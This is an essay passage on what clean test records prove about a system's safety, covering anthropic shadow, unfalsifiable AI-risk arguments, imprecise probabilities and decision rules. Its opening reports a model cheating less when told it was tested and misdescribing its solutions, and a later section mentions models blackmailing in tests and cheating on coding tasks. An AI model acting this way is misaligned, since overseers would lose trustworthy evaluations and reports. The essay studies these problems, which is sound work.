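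There is also evidence that some models act differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same mention reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

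This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also does not show that it can work this out for itself. In other environments, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. When the automatic graders did mark a run as cheating, peralice suspected a fault in the graders, but closer inspection showed that they were right and that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Developers take the possibility of such behaviour seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

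Test recognition affects the arithmetic in the same way as a blind spot in the check. If a system with the hazard would have a 50% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well in them, the detection probability cannot exceed 50%. An assessor who starts with a 10% probability that the system has the hazard then cannot get below 5.3% by running more of the same tests. A change in behaviour under observation mainly shows that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not by itself show that the system has the feared failure mode, just as most drivers who slow down for speed cameras are not dangerous.

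### Records that only survivors can read

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who studies sea life with a coarse net and concludes that there are no small fish. The catch would look the same even if the sea were full of them. A clean record can be similarly uninformative when a developer chooses which record to show. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a system, tests each on 10,000 demands and presents one that never failed. If every version fails on average once in 10,000 demands, each has only a 37% chance of a clean record, but there is a 99% chance that at least one will have one. The customer would almost certainly see a clean record whether the ten versions were good or bad.

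A failure that kills everyone who could have recorded it leaves no record for anyone to examine. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people who estimate the risk of catastrophes from their past frequency will therefore underestimate the risk of those that destroy observers.

Suppose there are a hundred planets with observers, and half the planets suffer a catastrophe that kills all observers nine times out of ten. Observers remain on the fifty planets that escaped the catastrophe and on five that suffered it, so only 5 of those 55 planets, or 9%, have such a catastrophe in their past. If the survivors took 9% as the true rate, their estimate would be too low by a factor of more than five, because the true rate is 50%.

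Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the bias exists but thinks its direct effect is modest. In most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, avoided only by luck, and that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it.

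In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) denies that survivorship biases estimates of how often catastrophes occur. Survivors do see too few catastrophes in their past, but their survival is also evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare. Thomas holds that these two effects cancel out, so the historical record supports a rate close to the observed one.

The two sides disagree about the terminal variant of the running example, in which a failure would leave nobody alive. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow takes it as given that there are people around to ask the question. A clean record is then certain whatever the failure probability, so it provides no information about that probability. Thomas's side holds that the survivors should also consider how likely it was that anyone would survive, which brings back the ordinary calculation.

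Whether survival counts as evidence can change the decision. An assessor who starts with a 10% probability for the hazard lowers it to 4% if survival counts and keeps it at 10% if it doesn't. Even at the usual payoffs, which understate the loss when a failure ends everything, deploying is better at 4% and holding is narrowly better at 10%.

A well-known thought experiment supports counting survival as evidence. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. New technologies resemble this case because the people who switch on a machine existed beforehand and could have calculated their chance of surviving. The history of life is a harder case because nobody was there at the start to make the calculation. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence there too,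 Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to treat nearly four billion years of survival as uninformative about vacuum decay, although they used a different method to reach a low upper limit on the risk.

But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have already faced. Humanity's long survival of asteroids, for example, is no evidence of whether a machine built last year is safe.

### Does a warning that no record can refute deserve any weight?

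Someone who refuses to give up a belief in some danger can also use all these reasons for distrusting a clean record. They can take any failure as confirmation and, if none is seen, say that the conditions for failure have not arisen, that nobody noticed it, or that the system is hiding something. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more powerful than humans will kill everyone if developers train it with anything like present methods.

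Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask for testable predictions about existing AI systems, not evidence from a superintelligence that nobody has built. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no such predictions. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly words are little evidence about a model's motives, because developers trained it to produce them. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

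One complaint is that the record cannot refute the warning, which means that *d* is 0 in the formula. The other is that there is no reason to believe the warning, which means that *h* is small. When *d* is 0, the probability of the hazard stays at *h*. A *d* of 0 doesn't justify setting *h* to zero or to a high value.

The cookie example is about *h*. Innocent and poisoned cookies look alike, so looking at them doesn't help us tell which they are. The plot is implausible because people rarely poison their coworkers. If this coworker had threatened the staff and bought poison last week, the same cookies would be frightening, though looking at them would be no more informative. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right to ask for specific evidence, but such evidence can support a warning even if no clean record could count against it.

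People also have long experience of coworkers, which they don't have of a new technology. Without that experience, any reason to call the danger rare or likely has to come from something else, such as an analysis of the design or the behaviour of related systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects to the idea that only empirical evidence counts. The objection has some force, because an engineer's calculation that a bridge cannot carry its intended load is a good reason to keep it closed, even if it has never collapsed.

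But the bridge calculation relies on well-tested mechanics, while much of the book's case relies on comparing AI training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is poor because evolution can act only on the genome, which contains little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a neural network. This is a better objection than unfalsifiability because it gives a reason to lower *h*.

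Supporters of a warning must also be consistent about what they count as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as models blackmailing people in tests and cheating on coding tasks, which they say are just what their theory predicts. By Yudkowsky's own rule, if these incidents support the theory, their absence would have counted against it, so the theory makes some predictions about present systems. Barnett and colleagues reply that the incidents look human rather than alien, and fit a theory of human-like drives better. Sober asks for this kind of comparison between theories. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, because evidence cannot count against a theory that is equally compatible with everything.

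They could answer that observation contradicts only one version of the theory, and fall back on a vaguer one. This is sometimes legitimate, but it doesn't let them keep their original probability for the hazard. Suppose an assessor's 10% for the hazard consists of 8% for a version that testing would reveal with 99% probability and 2% for a version that no test could reveal. After a clean record, the detectable version has a probability of about 0.1% and the hidden one about 2.2%. The assessor can still believe in the hidden version, but only slightly more strongly than before. In the running example, the total of 2.3% is well below the 9% at which deploying breaks even.

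Someone who gave the hidden version of the hazard a 10% probability from the start can keep that figure whatever the record shows. After the test, this person may look the same as someone who turned to the hidden version only because the record was clean, since both say the hazard must be hidden. The way to tell them apart is to ask both for their figures and reasons before the results come in.

Those figures may be very hard to defend. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom), the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, with a figure John Graunt worked out from London parish death records in 1662. He found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check this by repeating his sums, but there are no such records for a disaster that has never happened. If the detection probability is 0, experience won't correct a bad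 guess either, so someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at one in a million will disagree just as much after a century of clean operation.

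## Is it reasonable to refuse to give a probability, and can one then learn?

When one person puts the probability of the hazard at 10% and another puts it at one in a million, a third may reasonably ask why anyone should give a single number. The third person might say only that the probability lies between 1% and 50%, or might refuse to rule out any value between 0 and 1.

An *imprecise probability* represents such a state of belief by a set of probability functions. Each function gives every claim a single number and follows the usual rules of probability. The functions' numbers for a given claim form a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold definite opinions. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' theorem, and their new numbers form the new range.

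### The case for a single number

Whoever decides about deployment has to either deploy or hold. In the running example, deploying breaks even when the hazard has a probability of about 9%, so anyone who deploys acts as if the probability were lower than that, and anyone who holds acts as if it were higher. People who refuse to give a number still make this judgement, but they make it harder for others to challenge.

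Still, we can infer very little from one choice. A company that deploys might put the probability of the hazard at 8% or at one in a billion. We also can't tell whether the company was indifferent or undecided, a distinction that the philosopher Mark Kaplan draws in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia. An indifferent company has judged the two options equally good, so any small bonus for deploying would lead it to deploy. An undecided company hasn't made that judgement, and a small bonus may not be enough. If its range for the probability of the hazard is 1% to 50%, the expected result of deploying runs from a gain of 0.8 units per demand to a loss of about 4. A bonus of 0.1 units would hardly change that range, so the company could remain undecided.

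An older argument for using a single probability is that people who must always take one side or the other of a bet at a price they name risk a guaranteed loss unless their prices obey the rules of probability. The philosopher Seamus Bradley explains in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that this assumes nobody may decline both sides. Someone whose probability for the hazard ranges from 1% to 50% can avoid a guaranteed loss by paying at most $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the hazard is real, selling one only for $50 or more, and not trading at prices in between.

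In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) looks at what happens when someone declines several bets in a row. A bookmaker announces two bets on the same claim, then offers them one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not the claim is true.

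If the claim has probability *h*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*h* dollars and bet B is worth 25*h* − 10. Bet A is worth taking when *h* is below 60%, and bet B when *h* is above 40%, so at least one of them is worth taking at any single probability. But suppose someone's range is 10% to 80%. Across that range, the expected result of bet A goes from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. A rule that seems natural is that accepting and refusing are both reasonable when a bet has an expected gain at some probabilities in the range and an expected loss at others. Under that rule, this person may refuse bet A, then refuse bet B, and end up with nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed $5.

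A company could face similar bets. Suppose the claim is that a system has the hazard. Deploying the system then resembles bet A, because it makes money if the hazard is absent, and investing in a replacement resembles bet B, because it makes money if the hazard is present. A company that turned down both projects because the probability was too uncertain might give up a guaranteed profit.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. Under one, people must bet according to the midpoint of their range. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision ranges are meant to avoid. Under another, people must narrow their range to fit whatever they have just done, so putting on a raincoat would have to make them more confident of rain. A third rule forbids refusing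 both bets in sequence, so whether someone may refuse bet B depends on whether bet A came before it. Elga finds this unacceptable because, for someone who cares only about money, bet B has the same consequences either way.

### Replies to Elga

Elga later accepted, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not defeat maxmin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. People who follow maxmin can foresee that if they take bet A they will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, and that if they refuse A they will refuse B too and gain nothing. So they take both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against Elga's original objection, and Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also replies that a rule for ranges of probabilities can forbid refusing both bets.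 However, maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Others deny that a problem about choosing shows anything about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Elga's reasoning, if valid, would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if an imprecise probability is vague in the way that the boundary between tall and not tall is.

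Elga's example shows that it is unwise to judge each project separately when the probability is uncertain. But a company can avoid this mistake without settling on a number. Whatever the probability, taking both projects is better than taking neither, so the whole committee agrees on that comparison. The company only has to make the comparison before it turns down the first project.

Even if Elga is right that we should have sharp probabilities, his argument doesn't determine which ones. He explicitly allows that two people with the same evidence may reasonably hold different sharp probabilities. The people who started at 10% and at one in a million both meet his requirement, and they still disagree about whether to deploy.

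### The case for a range

Elga also gives a good example for the other side. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce, both of whom Elga quotes, hold that the evidence is too thin to support a number, and that anyone who gives one is claiming information they don't have. Joyce calls imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

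The usual way to assign a probability without evidence is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer depends on how one lists them. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, imagines an urn of a hundred marbles whose colours are completely unknown. A marble drawn at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being black if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but a 1 in 11 chance if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

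Failure probabilities raise the same difficulty. Laplace's prior gives equal weight to every value of *p*, which puts 99.999% of the probability above the break-even point. Someone with the same evidence might instead give equal weight to each tenfold range between one in a billion and 1, which puts only 56% above it.

A single probability can also hide how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. Both might get a 50% probability of heads, though only the first figure is based on evidence. Joyce would give the untested coin a range from 0% to 100%.

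Defenders of single numbers reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes their probabilities. By Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability for the tested coin from 50% to about 50.5%, and for the untested coin from 50% to 67%. This is a good reply when deciding whether to keep testing, because it shows that we would learn more from testing the untested coin. It doesn't explain why many people would prefer to bet on the tested coin today, and the two sides disagree about whether that preference is reasonable.

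A wide range of probabilities can have several causes, and the range alone does not show which one applies. Someone who hears contradictory reports from two equally reliable inspectors may end up with as wide a range as someone who has had no inspection. The limits of a range can also be as arbitrary as a single number. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, notes that nobody can name the lowest number that still belongs in the range, just as nobody can name the last shade of red before orange. Rinard suggests reading a range as an incomplete description. "Between 1% and 50%" would then exclude everything outside those limits and leave open how opinion is spread inside them. A company could use such a range without pretending that the limits are exact.

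New evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a fault has a probability of exactly 50%, and a warning lamp is wired to light either when the fault is present or when it is absent, but nobody has any idea which. If the lamp lights, the probability of the fault becomes the probability that the lamp is wired to light when the fault is present, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range widens just as much if the lamp stays dark. Roger White, whose coin puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia has the same structure, objects that someone who knows the range will widen either way should have started with the wide range. Defenders reply that each probability assignment in the range is updated sensibly, and that a lit lamp is evidence for the fault under some assignments and against it under others. In practice, this is a reason to find out how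 a monitor works before relying on its readings.

### Should governments use estimates of extinction risk from AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against giving a sharp probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to support such a number. The first is to count similar past events, but they think no past event is similar enough. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely.

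In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of these experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%, and three quarters of the forecasters said 1% or less.

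A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. One would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

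They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should instead choose policies that suit many different estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their reasons are partly political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

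The law professor Tokson (2024) replies in the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a new technology carries a serious risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends that they choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

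Tokson also thinks the estimates have more basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. One can estimate separately how likely it is that people will build AI more capable than themselves, that such AI will have goals contrary to human interests, and that it will then destroy humanity. Each part has some precedents, such as existing systems that pursued the wrong goal, or species that humans or invasive animals drove to extinction. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the overall risk.

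Breaking the question up makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it may not narrow the range. If each of the three probabilities could be anything from 10% to 90%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%, so the evidence for each would have to be fairly good before the result was much use. According to Tokson, most AI experts in one survey gave a probability of at least 10%. Half of the AI experts in the tournament gave 3% or less, though the tournament asked only about the years up to 2100.

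Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating any one of these figures as a measurement, but their case against restrictions is weaker. They write that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, and a reader commenting below their essay asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. A range that includes both 0.01% and 10% is not by itself a reason for or against restrictions. Putting the burden of proof on one side settles the matter, but that is a judgement about freedom and safety, which people could accept or reject whatever they thought about probabilities.

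### Why a range from 0 to 1 never narrows

The lack of a probability might be temporary if more evidence could narrow the range. Whether evidence can do this depends on the range one starts with.

A probability of *h* corresponds to odds of *h*/(1 − *h*), so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. If *d* is the detection probability, a clean record multiplies the odds of the hazard by 1 − *d*. Now take a *vacuous prior*, which contains every probability between 0 and 1 and therefore all positive odds. Pick any probability *q* between 0 and 1. The committee member who started with odds of

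*q*/(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

has a probability of exactly *q* after the clean record. Such a member exists for every *q*, provided that *d* is less than 1. The new range therefore contains everything between 0 and 1, just like the old one.

This is *belief inertia*. With a detection probability of 0.9, the member now at 50% was at 91% before, and the one now at 99% was at 99.9%. Every member's probability of danger has fallen, but the range is the same. Rinard imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. After four billion draws, all green, anyone sensible would be sure that all the marbles are green, but someone who started with the full range of probabilities would still have it.

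A person who starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.5, by contrast, ends with a range of about 0.001 to 0.09, because seeing no failure, with the same detection probability of 0.9, divides the odds at both ends by ten. In the running example the upper limit is now almost exactly at break-even, so practically the whole committee favours deploying. The odds at the top are still 99 times the odds at the bottom, but both are now low enough that the disagreement doesn't matter.

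Joyce accepts inertia in cases of real ignorance. In a passage quoted by Vallinder, he argues that people who know nothing about a coin's bias also know nothing about how the results of tosses should change their opinions. His position is consistent, but inertia is hard to confine to a few strange cases. If people adopt ranges because no opinion should go beyond the evidence, they must start with every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, which is nearly all of them before any evidence comes in. Vallinder shows that such people would keep a range from 0 to 1 for every claim that their evidence neither proves nor refutes.

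Knowing the objective chances would help people who start from total ignorance, but people learn those chances mostly by generalising from observation. Inertia prevents this, because no amount of evidence narrows the range of probabilities they consider possible. They would be as unable to say whether a familiar lift will work tomorrow as whether an untried reactor will. Anyone who claims total ignorance about a new system but still takes the lift must explain what limits they accept on the lift's probability of failure, and why they don't accept similar limits for the system.

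### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley proposed a model that starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the next demand and still learns. It describes each prior by two numbers. One is *t*, the failure probability before any testing. The other is *s*, which measures how stubborn the prior is, in units of demands. After *n* clean demands the probability of failure on the next one is

*st*/(*n* + *s*).

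A prior with a large *s* changes slowly with new evidence because it has the weight of *s* demands already seen. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes *s* and includes a prior for every *t* between 0 and 1. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability of failure on the next demand therefore ranges from 0 to *s*/(*n* + *s*).

With *s* = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before testing and 0 to 2/3 after one clean demand. After the 10,000 clean demands of the running example, it is 0 to about 2 in 10,000. The upper limit is still twenty times the break-even probability, so the expected result of deploying could be anywhere from a gain of 1 unit per demand to a loss of 19. About 200,000 clean demands would bring the upper limit down to break-even. Laplace's prior is the one in the set with *s* = 2 and *t* = 1/2, so his estimate of 1 in 10,002 lies in the middle of the range for 10,000 clean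 demands.

The model avoids inertia because evidence can substantially change every prior in the set, even the most pessimistic. With *s* = 2, a prior whose *t* is very close to 1 puts almost all its weight on the system failing on every demand. One demand without a failure rules that out, and the weight moves to other values of *p*, however little they had before.

The lower limit stays at 0 because no failure has occurred to raise it. The upper limit depends on *s*, and the record gives no basis for choosing *s*. If *s* were 1, the company would need about 100,000 clean demands to reach break-even, and if it were 10, about a million.

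### What happens if a failure might go unrecorded?

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, studied this model when observers sometimes make mistakes. In their version, each demand has a true outcome, which nobody sees, and a recorded outcome, which may be wrong. They asked how likely it is that the next demand's true outcome will be a failure.

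They proved that if every true outcome has some chance of being recorded as any other, the range stays at 0 to 1, however many demands the observers record and however rare their mistakes are. The theorem assumes that the set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty, as Walley's does. It holds when the error rate is known, and Piatti and colleagues extend it to error rates that are unknown and vary from one observation to the next.

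When no failure has been recorded, the upper limit on the probability of failure falls below 1 only if a failure could never be recorded as a success. False alarms alone would not prevent learning.

The reason is that a demand with no observed failure no longer refutes the most pessimistic priors. Someone almost certain that the system always fails can now say that it failed again and the observer missed it. If observers miss one failure in a hundred, the chance that they would miss 10,000 in a row is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but a prior can be closer to certainty than that. In one example from Piatti and colleagues, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, a graph of the answer for every *t* from 0 to 1 seems to show that it never exceeds about 0.34. Only a close-up of *t* above 0.99999 shows that the answer climbs to 1.

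This makes the result less worrying in practice. Piatti and colleagues note that excluding the extreme priors would restore learning, but would be incompatible with complete ignorance. If the company rules out every *t* above 0.99 and observers miss one failure in a hundred, the upper limit after 10,000 clean records is again about 2 in 10,000.

Excluding those priors helps much less if the same blind spot may hide every failure. With a 10% chance of that, a member who started at 99% will still be at about 99% after 10,000 clean records, because that member always considered a blind monitor far more likely than 10,000 real successes. The company would have to check the monitor itself, for example by causing harmless failures on purpose to see whether it records them.

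### What must someone assume in order to learn?

Every way to avoid inertia requires excluding some opinions that the evidence hasn't ruled out. The proposals differ in which opinions they exclude and in how explicit the exclusion is.

Rinard argues that a range from 0 to 1 was never reasonable. Suppose you know that one urn contains a million marbles, all green except one, and you know nothing about the colours in another. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so your whole range for drawing green from the second must lie below 0.999999. This assumes that ignorance calls for being far from certain, which few people would dispute.

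Even a limit this generous makes a surprisingly large difference if the testing is fair. The table shows the effect of several upper limits in the two-value version of the running example, where the system fails either once in 10,000 demands or once in a million.

| Highest starting probability for the hazard | Clean demands needed before the whole range favours deploying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23,000 |
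| 90% | 45,000 |
| 99% | 70,000 |
| 99.9999% | 163,000 |
| No limit below 100% | Never |

Moving the limit from 50% to 99.9999% makes the required record only seven times as long, so a company that can easily run the extra tests need not argue much about the exact limit. If it can't test beyond 10,000 demands, the limit determines whether a clean record is enough, and it is enough only for people whose starting probability was about 21% or less.

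These figures assume that everyone agrees how likely a clean record is with and without the hazard. Often they don't, because the failure probability could have many values and people disagree about how likely each one is. Vallinder proves that limiting the starting probability is then not enough to ensure learning. Suppose every member must give the next demand a failure probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. One member may start at just under 1 in 1,000 and hold that estimate as firmly as someone who has already watched ten million demands. After 10,000 clean demands, this member's estimate has hardly changed. However long the record, some members are stubborn enough for this to happen, so the range of estimates never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

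Bradley concludes that stubbornness should be limited. Setting a maximum for *s* gives the same limits as Walley's model, and the range then closes in on the true value as evidence accumulates. Bradley admits that the evidence doesn't determine the maximum. He sees the choice as an attitude to risk, since some people are more willing than others to draw conclusions early and sometimes be wrong. In the running example, this amounts to asking people how long a clean record would have to be to change their minds. Someone who says "200,000 demands" has in effect chosen *s* = 2. If someone says that no record would be long enough, they have refused to set a maximum, and the company has no reason to expect more tests to persuade them.

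Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, places the requirement on the committee as a whole. According to Bradley, Moss holds that a reasonable set of opinions must respond to evidence in a way that rules out inertia. Bradley objects that limiting each member's stubbornness already rules it out. Either way, one assumes before seeing any evidence that it will be worth learning from.

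Another proposal changes the way people update. After each piece of evidence, they drop every member that had given that evidence too low a probability. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the system in the two-value example passes 50,000 demands. Any member that was nearly certain of the hazard gave this record less than a 1% chance and is dropped, so the top of the range falls from 100% to about 67%. But if the results arrive in five batches of 10,000, every member gave each batch at least a 37% chance, so none is dropped and the range doesn't change. The same tests therefore give different ranges depending on how often the results are reported. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can also matter, and that the rule may leave no members at all. People must also choose the threshold, since the evidence doesn't determine it.

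Vallinder prefers two other options. The first is to let people leave out some probability functions that are compatible with the evidence, and to admit that how cautious to be is partly a matter of taste. The objection that a sharp number goes beyond the evidence is then much weaker, because a useful range does so too, though usually not as far. The second is to keep all the functions but give each a weight that rises or falls with the evidence. After 10,000 demands without a failure, a function that still predicts failure on the next one would stay in the set but have very little weight. Someone would have to choose the starting weights and decide how low a function's weight must fall before a company may ignore it and deploy.

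## Does planning for the worst case tell us what to do?

After 10,000 demands without a failure, Walley's model puts the probability of failure in the running example between 0 and about 2 in 10,000 per demand. The expected result of deploying is then between a gain of 1 unit and a loss of 19 units per demand, while holding earns 0. The company could compare expected values if it had a single probability, but with a range it needs another rule. The best-known rule is to compare worst cases.

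### Worst cases with and without probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a statistical procedure when nobody knows which of several probability distributions produces the data. His rule was to pick the procedure whose largest expected loss across those distributions is smallest. In terms of gains, this is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst result is best. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald thought the rule reasonable for an experimenter who has no prior.

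A cruder version of maximin ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. The worst outcome of deploying is a failure that loses 100,000 units, and the worst outcome of holding is 0, so the company would hold. It would still hold after a trillion demands without a failure, because a failure would still be possible. Nobody could live by this rule, since almost anything a person does could end in death. For evidence to affect the decision, the company has to compare expected results over a set of probabilities that the evidence can change.

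In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people seem to reason from a set of probabilities. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if the ball drawn is that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the urn with known proportions.

No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one, and the same goes for red. But the chances of black and red must add up to 100%.

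A range of probabilities does fit them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 1/3 and 2/3, and values each bet by its worst case. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $33, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50. Preferring the known urn is common in experiments, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some in which it was rarer than people usually suppose.

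### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published their result as a journal article in 1989, turned this way of choosing into a general theory called *maxmin expected utility*. The value of an option *f* is

*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of E*P*[*u*(*f*)].

Here *C* is a set of probability functions, *u* measures how good each outcome is, and E*P* is the expected value according to *P*. The person chooses the option with the highest *V*.

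Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from axioms about which options a person prefers. Some of the axioms are standard: the person can rank any two options, the rankings are consistent with one another, very small changes in the odds don't reverse a clear preference, and an option that is at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall.

The important changes concern mixtures, in which a random device with known odds decides which option the person gets. Ordinary expected utility requires that if someone prefers *f* to *g*, mixing both with any third option leaves the preference unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good whatever happens, which they call *certainty independence*. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

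Ellsberg described an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportions. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning whatever the proportions are, so a cautious person may prefer this to choosing a colour directly. Mixing a bet with a fixed payment doesn't give the same protection, because the chance of winning the bet still depends on the proportions.

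Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the formula describes them for some *u* and some *C*. The preferences also determine *C* uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

So anyone who accepts the axioms has to choose by maxmin with some set of probabilities. But uncertainty aversion is one of those axioms, so the theorem cannot persuade someone who sees no reason for caution. Another axiom requires that a person can rank any two options, so the theorem doesn't apply to the undecided company in the previous section.

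The theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set. One person may use 1/3 to 2/3 for the unknown urn and another 0 to 1, and both can satisfy every axiom. *C* is derived from a person's choices, not from the evidence, so a company that doesn't yet know what to choose can't use the theorem to find its *C*. The economist Klaus Nehring (2009) makes the related point that all theorems of this kind redescribe behaviour compactly but don't explain it.

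### The running example under different rules

Under maxmin the company doesn't deploy, because the worst expected result of deploying is a loss of 19 units, and the result of waiting is 0. It keeps waiting until the upper limit on the failure probability falls to break-even, which takes about 200,000 demands without a failure in all. Sending only a share *x* of demands to the system doesn't help, because the worst expected result is then a loss of 19*x* units, which is still worse than 0 for any share above zero.

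The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case too. If the worst case has weight *α* and the best case 1 − *α*, deploying is worth

(1 − *α*) × 1 − *α* × 19 = 1 − 20*α*.

The company therefore deploys if *α* is below 0.05. Hurwicz meant *α* to measure pessimism, but here it works like a probability that the true value is at the bad end of the range. The company has no better grounds for choosing *α* than for choosing a probability.

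*Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) discusses a similar rule from robust statistics, which combines the worst case with a best estimate instead of the best case. Suppose the company's best estimate of the failure probability is 4 in a million, which gives an expected gain of 0.6 units. Under this rule, it deploys if it gives the worst case a weight below about 3%. If the worst case is instead a system that always fails, the weight must be below about 6 in a million.

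*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the system never fails, a company that holds forgoes 1 unit per demand. If the failure probability is 2 in 10,000, deploying leaves the company 19 units worse off than holding. A company that must choose all or nothing therefore holds.

If it can divide the demands, it does better by deploying on a few. With a share *x*, its regret is 1 − *x* if the system is safe and 19*x* if it is dangerous. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

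19*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 0.05.

The company deploys on 5% of demands, which lowers its largest possible regret only from 1 unit to 0.95. But the share is about *n*/200,000 after *n* clean demands, so it would grow to half after 100,000. Someone following maxmin would still not use the system at that point.

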